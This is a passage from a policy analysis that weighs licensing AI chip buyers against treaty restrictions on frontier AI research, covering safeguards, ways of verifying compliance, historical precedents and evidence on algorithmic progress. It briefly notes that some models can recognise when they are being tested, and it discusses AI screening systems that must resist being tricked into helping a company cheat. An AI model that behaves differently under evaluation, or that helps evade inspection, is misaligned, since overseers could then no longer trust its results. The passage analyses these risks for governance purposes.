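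In March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked these measures. She found that the government had probably violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for public criticism, and that the designation was probably arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under another law. Both rulings were preliminary.

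The dispute was about government contracts, so the comparison with chip licensing is imperfect. A government can choose its own suppliers, and Anthropic could still sell to private customers. A developer that lost its licence to run chips might have nothing to sell. If Congress copied the exemption in export law, the developer also could no longer challenge the decision as arbitrary. It could still argue retaliation, but it would have to prove the officials' motive, which they could conceal by citing national security in general terms.

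Officials might be able to pressure a company just by delaying its licence. Suppose a laboratory owns 100,000 chips that cost $31,000 each and last four years. If the chips sit idle while it waits for a renewed operating licence, they lose about $2.1 million in value a day, or $190 million over 90 days. Salaries and lost customers would add to that. Many companies would give in to the officials long before a court heard the case.

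Favouritism is just as hard to detect from one decision. For example, the UAE list includes Elon Musk's X.AI but not Anthropic. A company with no plans to build there would have had little reason to seek approval, so the omission alone is weak evidence of punishment. A similar omission would be far more serious under a domestic scheme that required every large developer to get permission.

### Safeguards and their costs

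Published criteria would make unequal treatment easier to spot. BIS would have to state what made MGX eligible for favourable review, and other investors could ask for the same treatment. But buyers can arrange their affairs to meet published criteria, and fixed categories can restrict the wrong companies. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November rule and face immediate disruption unless they already have "approved" status. The law could let officials depart from the criteria in an emergency, as long as the exception expires after, say, 90 days unless they publish a new rule.

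Deadlines make it harder for officials to punish an applicant by delaying a decision, although officials may have to decide before they understand a complicated ownership structure. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would reward applicants who withhold information, while automatic refusal would let officials reject a critic without giving a reason. I think a case that misses its deadline should pass automatically to a different body, and officials should be able to pause the deadline only once.

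Written reasons let an applicant challenge a decision and let auditors compare it with other cases. In cases like Megaspeed's, they could also expose an informant or reveal what intelligence agencies know. The usual compromise is to give the company a summary and a judge the full file, but the company then has to answer evidence it can't see.

Having several agencies vote on a licence makes it harder to grant one as a favour, but a strict voting rule makes it easier to deny one as punishment. Suppose four departments vote, and each has an independent 20% chance of giving in to improper pressure. The table shows how often pressure would change the outcome.

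| Votes needed to approve | Improper approval of a bad buyer | Improper refusal of a good buyer |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.2% | 59% |
| Three of four | 2.7% | 18% |

The percentages are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, because all four departments answer to the same president, who can pressure them all if he or she cares enough. Fixed terms would make the decision-makers more independent, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect senior officials from dismissal. A voting rule should at least let any two departments force a vote within 30 days, so that the chair can't prevent one. The extra votes would take time, and officials could more easily blame each other for a bad decision.

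An appeal outside the agency would give refused companies a fairer hearing. But judges know less than specialists about chips and intelligence, and technology can change before a case ends. Approvals need a different procedure, because a government can't easily retrieve chips after delivery. Large approvals could take effect only after ten days, giving another department or an inspector general time to object. This would make honest buyers wait a little longer, and departments could use objections to bargain over unrelated matters.

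Officials could also keep a public log of contacts about pending cases, including messages from politicians, companies and lobbyists. It would probably have shown whether Nvidia's lawyer wrote to BIS in August 2025 and whose permission he had. If the log recorded every conversation, companies might stop asking useful technical questions, or use intermediaries the law didn't cover. Officials could keep routine questions private and publish sensitive entries after the decision. A law signed in August 2025 already requires annual reports to Congress on license applications involving listed companies in China and other embargoed countries. Those reports do not cover a sale to an approved company in Abu Dhabi.

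Disclosure alone would not have prevented the conflict over the UAE, since the public already knew about the World Liberty investment. The law could move a case from political appointees to an independent body whenever the buyer or its owners had recently paid the family of a senior official. Buyers might then make a payment on purpose if they expected the independent body to be more lenient. Banning sales to buyers with these financial ties would be simpler, but it could deny chips to a useful ally because of investments that had nothing to do with the application.

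Control shared between countries is the best protection against one government's private interests. A licence might need approval from both the exporting country and the country where the chips will run. The two governments would have to trust each other with evidence, which they don't always do now. Singapore's government says it asked the United States for help with Megaspeed in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. Joint approval would also give each government a veto it could use in unrelated trade disputes. An urgent restriction could wait weeks for a foreign minister to agree.

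The power to freeze deliveries temporarily, which might have helped with Megaspeed, would leave officials the discretion they need when a new threat appears, even if large approvals became slower and harder. But a president could use a freeze against a critic, so the government should compensate a company whose deliveries it froze without good cause. Paying $2.1 million a day for 100,000 idle chips would discourage abuse, but it would also make honest officials hesitate when the evidence is uncertain.

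## How research restrictions would be written and enforced

The wording of a research ban matters a great deal because an official who abused it could send someone to prison over an experiment or an article, whereas abuse of a chip licence can leave a company's machines idle. The most detailed wording so far appears to be in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would limit AI research as well as chips and training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that people obey such limits. Both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

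### What the treaty would restrict

Article VIII of the treaty covers research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and it lists four kinds of such research.

| Restricted research | Reason |
|---|---|
| Training methods that significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose models towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute they need | Models would keep improving even if nobody ran larger training runs |
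| Methods for training across unmonitored sites, or for evading the limits on training runs | Inspectors would have to find many small clusters instead of a few large ones |
| Better ways to manufacture AI chips | Monitoring works partly because so few factories can make them |
| Faster or more efficient AI chips | A data centre that needs less electricity is easier to hide |

The treaty's technical body would classify all such work as either banned or controlled, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. The draft does not specify which class each of the four kinds belongs in, so a chip designer can't tell whether their work would be monitored or banned.

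Governments would also have to stop people from helping with banned research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues wrote this broad list for cases such as a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Read literally, the list would also cover a professor who explained a banned method in a lecture.

Research on specific applications is unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The treaty encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

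Each member country would send a representative to the technical body's research division, which would answer researchers' questions and revise the categories. In an emergency, the head of the body could change the boundary immediately, under the same thirty-day power that applies to the chip thresholds. The procedure for ordinary changes is less clear. The treaty lists the articles whose technical definitions the body may propose to change, but omits Article VIII. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, included it, so the omission may be a mistake.

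The earlier version was also much broader, restricting any improvement in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues narrowed this by adding the words "significantly" and "dramatically", and by covering other kinds of AI only if they would lead towards superintelligence. Yet their commentary still says the ban would need to cover all research that might make models more capable or cheaper to train, so a researcher could get different answers from the article and the commentary about what is banned.

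### Why restrict research at all

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They propose it because they think a limit on training runs would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If a model takes F operations to train today, an equally capable one would take

F × 3^(−n)

after n years. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today, the most the treaty would allow, would take 10^22 in just over four years. Anyone could do a run of that size without permission, even on sixteen unmonitored H100s. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

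Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could make the treaty's thresholds obsolete with little warning. A different approach to AI might also need so few chips that limiting them would hardly affect it.

This is a good argument that limits on training can't hold forever by themselves. How soon they would fail is less certain, because the threefold trend comes from years when researchers could get more chips every year. The argument also doesn't show that a research ban would work. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and gives this as the reason for controlling AI mainly through hardware.

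### Three borderline projects

Suppose a university group finds a change to training software that lets a language model reach the same performance with 20% less compute. A 20% saving is not dramatic, so Article VIII would seem to allow the work, though the commentary suggests a ban. Judging each project separately would also miss how savings combine. Five independent savings of 20% would cut compute to 0.8^5, or about a third, of the original, which is as large a reduction as a typical year's progress brings. And the group could not know the size of its saving before running the experiment. A clearer rule would restrict experiments that compare training methods for general-purpose models, whatever their results. That would stop many harmless projects, but researchers would know in advance whether theirs was legal.

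An interpretability tool helps researchers see which parts of a model produce a particular answer. It doesn't train anything, so the technical body would probably leave it unrestricted or put it in the controlled class. But if the tool showed that half of a model did nothing useful, somebody could use the finding to design a cheaper model. Article VIII has no general exemption for safety research. The treaty's article on training allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but testing a finished model is only one part of safety work. A cautious laboratory would want one ruling before building the tool and another before publishing the results.

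A hospital that trains a model to find tumours in X-rays is in a much safer legal position, although it might need permission if the training run was large. A company that trains an existing chatbot, by trial and error, to reason through a diagnosis is a harder case. The purpose is medical, but the method might also improve the chatbot's reasoning about law or programming. Regulators could find out by trying the method in another field, but that experiment might itself be restricted research. The treaty also counts "scientific discovery" as a specific application, but a system that could make discoveries across the sciences would have much of the general ability that the treaty is meant to prevent.

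### How many researchers, and how much they would still do

Each government would need an agency to stay in touch with researchers whose work comes close to restricted research, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may have to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

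Scher and colleagues consider tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people the agencies would have to watch. They added up the contributors listed for six leading models and got 2,708, then raised this to about 5,000 because some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough detail. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. The head of an Amazon research laboratory, however, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. If the ban also covered chip research, it would affect companies that employ about a million people, though only a few thousand of them may be crucial.

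Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how seriously people take enforcement. If researchers duplicate much of one another's work, losing 90% of the effort would reduce progress by much less than 90%. The table shows how long better methods would take to cut the compute needed for a given capability a hundredfold, starting from the threefold annual trend.

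| Remaining effort | Years, if progress falls in proportion to effort | Years, if progress falls with the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 42 | 13 |
| 1% | 420 | 42 |

Even the least favourable of these results would add about nine years, which is a long time in AI. But the table is based on people doing the research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. The threat of prison does not deter copied programs, and a small model may run on ordinary, unmonitored hardware. However, monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

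### How inspectors would check

Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance, and sorts them by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, review before publication |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what models write |
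| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Protecting unpublished algorithms and models that can do AI research |

The targets of enforcement differ because the likely violators differ. A government might run a secret project with its own data centre. An established company might break the rules inside a declared laboratory, and a few academics might continue the research on their own because they believe in it.

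**Whistleblowers.** Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. The treaty would void confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher also proposes financial rewards, modelled on a US programme for reporting securities fraud that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants in that programme receive 10–30% of the money regulators collect. Exposing a secret military laboratory would not produce a fine, so governments would have to fund those rewards themselves.

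If each member of a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 200 people has an 87% chance of being reported that year, and a project of five has a 5% chance. The chance could be much lower for a state project, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. Whistleblowing still looks most useful against large projects, which are also the most likely to reach the frontier.

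Under the treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it. An interviewer could ask a former laboratory scientist what she has worked on since the ban, then compare her answers with her colleagues' answers and her employer's records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.

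When foreign officials interview a researcher, her own government could send someone to sit in and prevent misconduct. That would protect her, but it would also discourage her from revealing a project her government was running. A private interview abroad, with asylum available, would be more informative, though few governments would readily allow it.

Scher also includes lie detectors, despite doubts about their reliability, because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Suppose officials test 30,000 researchers, 30 of whom are breaking the law, and the test catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent. It would flag 24 guilty people and about 1,500 innocent ones. Investigating everyone flagged would place a serious burden on the innocent.

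**Code review.** Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep offering their existing models, so their engineers would still write a lot of code. Scher proposes that an AI system screen this code, along with experiment logs and research documents. The system would report nothing if an engineer made the company's website faster, but if she added a new training algorithm, it would alert inspectors that the change appeared to be restricted research, without showing them the rest of the company's code.

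Inspectors would have to make sure the company ran the right screening system on all its code. The system would also have to understand advanced research, resist attempts to trick it, and not help the company cheat. An engineer could still keep forbidden code on a private laptop, so Scher suggests further checks, including monitoring software on work devices and resident auditors, like the inspectors who have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. At least five employees from different divisions could also regularly sign a statement that the company was doing no restricted research. That would be cheap, but it wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat.

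**Review of training runs.** Inspectors at declared data centres would check the code for any training run above the monitoring threshold against the treaty's list of approved techniques. The developer would have to remove any method that wasn't on the list, and its presence would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This check could expose research done on a few hidden chips, because a group that discovered a better method that way would probably want a much larger cluster to exploit it, and most large clusters would be in declared data centres.

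The review can't cover a secret data centre. It also works better for algorithms than for improvements in training data, which can raise a model's capabilities without any unusual code. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a model was trained on, but Scher says they aren't ready for this purpose. Inspectors could test finished models for unexplained gains in ability, but nobody can yet reliably predict how capable a model should be after a given training run. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested.

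Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems learn to do the research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any people who might reveal it. The treaty allows short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country. But its Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve each one by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The earlier draft required only a majority of a 15-member council. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, but no government has ever requested one.

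### What earlier restrictions achieved

In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker presents the historical examples as things governments have done before "to some extent", and cautions against taking them as proof that the proposal is normal. This caution is sensible because the record is mixed.

**Nuclear secrets.** The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, even privately, unless officials chose to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government enforces the rule with security clearances, fines and prison sentences. Congress relaxed the law in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations.

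Secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not prevent it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies in the wartime programme. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. They still had no uranium or plutonium, and control of those materials has probably done more than secrecy to limit the number of nuclear powers. This suggests that a ban on AI research would also need controls on scarce hardware.

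**The *Progressive* case.** In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its reporter had put the explanation together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article in March at the government's request. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the magazine then published the article. The restriction had lasted about six months, and no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this question remains open, and conclude from the case that an agency must be able to make everyday decisions about what is secret.

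**Secret patents.** The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish, or sometimes even use, an invention described in a patent application. Officials can renew an order every year, and around 6,000 have been in force in recent years. Most orders seem to work, but public protest can lead the government to withdraw one. In 1978 it put an order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after his university and the press protested. The law would miss much AI research, because officials find inventions by reading patent applications, and researchers often publish a method or keep it secret without applying for a patent.

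**Encryption.** Until 1996 American arms-export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence. Scher and colleagues cite these rules as a restriction on private development and use, but using encryption inside the United States was legal. The rules held back companies that sold software worldwide but did much less to stop free programs from spreading. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his program PGP appeared on foreign computers, and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, which people could legally take abroad.

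Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to post his encryption code online, sued the government over rules that required a license to do so. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the rules unlawfully restrained his speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide it. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, although the government may still have good reason to regulate what the code does. In 2001 a third court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

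Under these rulings, the US government could probably defend a ban on running certain training experiments, because such a ban regulates conduct. It would have a much harder time defending a rule that required permission to publish a mathematical idea, or the treaty's ban on teaching. US export law already treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, but it generally exempts published information and basic research meant for publication.

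**Genetic engineering.** In July 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists appear to have observed the pause. At the Asilomar conference in California the following February, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules and to keep avoiding the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, soon broke them by using a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and then destroyed the material. The NIH relaxed the rules over the next few years as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

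In January 2012 scientists who had made bird flu spread between ferrets agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. A US advisory board had asked them to leave key details out of two papers, but it dropped the request after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This affected about twenty projects, roughly half of which later got permission to continue. The government replaced the funding pause with case-by-case review in December 2017. President Trump ordered a new halt to funding in May 2025. None of these funding rules banned privately funded research.

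The biology pauses worked as well as they did partly because they were specific and temporary, and because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of those needed public money. Frontier AI also involves few laboratories, but private investors fund most of the work, and the treaty's halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with limits on funding and publication, since most researchers want legal, respectable jobs. These limits might change what universities work on, but they would put little pressure on a company that already keeps its methods secret and funds its own research.

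Some proponents of research restrictions also want to offer researchers other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments and Russia set up a centre that paid weapons scientists for peaceful work. A similar programme for AI researchers would be expensive at current salaries, but someone with a good job is less likely to join a secret project.

### Objections and replies

**The scope is too vague.** People should be able to tell what a criminal law prohibits before they act, and the three borderline projects show how hard this would be. Scher and colleagues reply that a precise definition would be easy to evade. If governments banned only today's machine learning, researchers would have a reason to develop something else. Scher and colleagues rely on the technical body to answer questions and update the rules, but they admit their own definition of AI may be too broad.

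Flexible rules are easier to accept for granting permits than for imposing prison sentences. A law could limit criminal penalties to people who ignored a specific written warning and protect anyone who relied on an official ruling. Emergency changes to which research is restricted should also give researchers a few days to stop work, since a lawful experiment could otherwise become a crime while it is under way.

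**A research ban would hold back safety research.** Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, often need to train models and experiment on capable ones. Many also hope that more advanced AI will help them with this work. A ban could stop both, and fear of breaking it could deter people from permitted research near its limits.

Scher and colleagues argue that a long halt would give safety researchers more time, and researchers could keep studying existing models. They also think that an AI system able to solve the hardest alignment problems might already be too dangerous to trust, and that companies have published no detailed plan for using one. Their argument is reasonable if safety research mainly needs time, but weaker if progress requires experiments on stronger systems. An explicit exemption for interpretability and other safety work would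 ease some of the fear that a halt would hold back safety research, at little risk.

Enforcing research restrictions requires too much surveillance. Scher's list of enforcement methods includes monitoring employees' devices, searching properties and running sting operations. He acknowledges that governments could misuse some of these methods, and favours automated systems that would involve a human reviewer only when they found a likely violation. The earlier draft by Scher and colleagues provided for monitoring researchers' employment and whereabouts, but the current one mentions only employment.

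If the monitoring were automated, officials would not read most of the material, but researchers would still know that software was scanning it. They might avoid criticising the ban in private messages, or stop exploring an idea before they knew whether it was forbidden. The monitoring would be easier to justify if it covered only the work devices of employees at declared organisations, and if anything further required a judge's approval.

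**Governments could use research restrictions against critics.** An agency that reviews papers before publication could delay one that embarrassed the government by calling it restricted research. The author could hardly argue in public, because explaining why the work was harmless might mean revealing it. The treaty would also give authoritarian governments an accepted reason to keep lists of scientists, question them and check where they work.

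Scher and colleagues reply that the present course threatens freedom more. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and that international control, narrow powers and openness would limit abuse.

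The comparison would persuade only someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban. It also doesn't show that every proposed power is necessary. International control may help less than it seems to, because the United States and China could both benefit from silencing the same critic. An independent court with access to the secret file would be a better safeguard, but the treaty doesn't require one.

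**The treaty would sacrifice beneficial AI capabilities.** Scher and colleagues accept this loss and think it is worthwhile to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction. They would keep existing models and specialised research available, but the loss could still be large, because many specialised systems are adapted from general-purpose models, which would stop improving. If the technical body banned work on more efficient AI chips, even permitted uses would miss out on electricity savings. A hospital could keep running its approved diagnostic model, but only on chips no more efficient than those that existed when the ban began.

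## Choosing between the two or combining them

A government that can start with only one restriction has good reasons to license chip buyers first. Officials can count chips and get much of the information they need from a few sellers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of plans for enforcing AI agreements, reports that the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Nobody has a similar list of the people who could improve a training method.

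A chip licence also burdens companies more than individuals, and its mistakes are easier to correct than those of a research restriction. An agency that wrongly refuses a buyer can approve it a month later, but no agency can give a researcher back years spent in prison or easily rebuild a research group that has scattered.

Yet irreversibility is also the best reason to restrict research early. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. It rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Inspectors can at least search for untracked chips, but a published training method makes every chip more useful, including those held by unlicensed buyers.

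### How quickly a chip limit wears out

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A training run that occupies 16 H100s today would need 5.3 of them next year, 1.8 the year after and 0.6 a year later. The number of chips falls from N to M in

t = ln(N ÷ M) ÷ ln(g)

years, where g is the yearly reduction and ln is the natural logarithm. From 16 chips to one, that is 2.77 ÷ 1.10, or just over two and a half years. One chip could then do what now takes the whole unmonitored allowance under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

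The threefold figure comes from work by Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, collects three estimates of between three- and fourfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer, higher result by Ho and colleagues of about sixfold. Their paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also includes a direct check on 12 models, which gave a fivefold yearly reduction.

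MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest range, 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimate measures how much less compute developers needed to match earlier models between 2023 and 2025, and it includes gains from post-training, the later stages that refine a model.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | From 16 H100s to one | From 10,000 H100s to 16 |
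|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Sixfold | 19 months | 3.6 years |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 19 months |

The last column starts at 10,000 H100s because Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres of about that size or larger. At a threefold rate, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today could be done within the treaty's limit in about six years.

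All of these rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may explain most of the gain. If so, a research restriction would have to cover people who select and clean data as well as people who design models.

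A chip limit can still slow AI progress substantially while methods improve, though it would not stop it. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that is equivalent to 15 times as much compute each year with unchanged methods. If governments froze training compute at today's level and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the equivalent growth over two years would be ninefold instead of 225-fold.

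### What it cost to invent better methods

A chip limit might also slow improvement in methods, because researchers test their ideas by training models. To estimate this effect, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail.

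For each innovation, Barnett read the original paper and added up the compute used to train every model in it, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' hardware. Some figures came from the researchers themselves. The table gives a few examples, with hardware speed converted to H100s at about 1,000 trillion operations per second each.

| Innovation | Year | Compute used (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
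|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into pieces | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's weights and the numbers used to update them among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do part of the Transformer's arithmetic | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| FP8-LM, training with 8-bit numbers | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
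| Multi-head latent attention, a change to the Transformer's design | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible amount of compute. Most of these do the same calculation in a more efficient order, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips because they were methods for running large clusters. A cap on total operations would have allowed ZeRO, for example, but a cap of 8 H100s would have blocked it.

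Barnett then asked how many innovations would have fitted under various compute caps. About half needed no more hardware than the equivalent of 8 H100s, and about half used no more compute than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in four days at 40% utilisation. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also doubts that US export controls will slow it much in rival countries, because they probably have enough chips for the experiments.

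But the experiments are getting bigger. Among innovations that used significant compute, total compute rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold. Computing performance per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use 1,000 H100s, and the median innovation that needs significant compute will use 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would be only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

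His list suggests that a strict cap would already hurt more than the "about half" result implies. All eight innovations from 2024 used more compute than GPT-2's training, and seven used more than 30 times as much. The hardware result is less certain than the compute result because 13 of the 36 innovations, including nine of the 11 that used the most compute, have no hardware figure.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work that confirmed a method at scale. He also left out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These omissions make research appear to have used less compute than it did. But researchers with fewer chips would probably stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas that need less compute, so the amount they used in the past isn't the minimum they needed.

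### Inventing a method and benefiting from it

Someone can invent a method on a few chips and still need thousands to benefit much from it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this when they tried to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers first removed improvements from a small Transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements overlapped.

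Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. In the scaling law L = a × C^(−b), the Transformer had a larger b, so its loss fell faster as compute increased. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute used for notable models in 2023 gives a gap of 352 times.

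A second change, a better balance between model size and amount of data, contributed a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. The total gain is about 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute, but perhaps only 20-fold for a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP.

These results make a chip limit look more durable. A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, work that needs 16 H100s would need only one after 3.7 years. A 20-fold gain over the same period is about 1.3-fold a year, and the same reduction would take ten years. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers with few chips might also fail to recognise a major discovery, because a method that works best at large scale can look ordinary in a small test.

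This effect would protect the treaty's limit less than it would protect a limit on the largest clusters. The 2023 scale in these calculations is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in 24 days. Small groups can therefore already get the full 352-fold benefit of the Transformer. They would miss only gains that appear at larger scales.

The experiments behind this evidence were also small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the conclusions about 2023 depend on extending its curve a long way. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in data or the newer training methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

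Barnett's finding is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. The Transformer brought the largest gain in their calculation, yet it was invented on eight graphics chips from 2016, which no practical chip limit would have prevented. A limit on large training runs could still have kept developers from getting the later, larger benefits. Licensing chips therefore looks more useful for delaying the use of good ideas than for preventing their discovery.

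### Distributed training

Chip licensing works best if a large training run needs a large data centre. Distributed training reduces that need by spreading one run across distant sites. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do this. One group has trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, among participants who did not have to trust one another.

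Governments could respond by lowering the number of chips that people may hold without monitoring. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group might disguise it. Barnett also mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, just about enough to hold and run the largest open models, whose weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Training normally needs several times as much memory, because the chips must also store corrections for each weight, so a memory limit would interfere more with training than with use.

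A narrow restriction on research into training over slow connections could support the chip limit. Such training methods help people avoid a limit on cluster size, and relatively few researchers work on them. But the methods also have ordinary uses, such as training across two data centres when neither can get enough electricity for the whole run. The restriction would also come too late for methods already published.

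### When AI systems do the research

An AI system that could do research by itself would weaken both buyer licensing and research restrictions, because someone could copy the model and use it to search for better methods on a small cluster, without human researchers. Governments might never be able to verify that the developer had deleted every copy, so Barnett argues that preventing the training of such models would be much easier than controlling them afterwards.

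Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates whether this kind of research could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. In his model, progress makes AI researchers more efficient, so the same chips do more work, and more capable, so they can do more of the necessary tasks. Both kinds of improvement must be fast enough. For efficiency, the condition is

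r = λ × η ÷ β > 1

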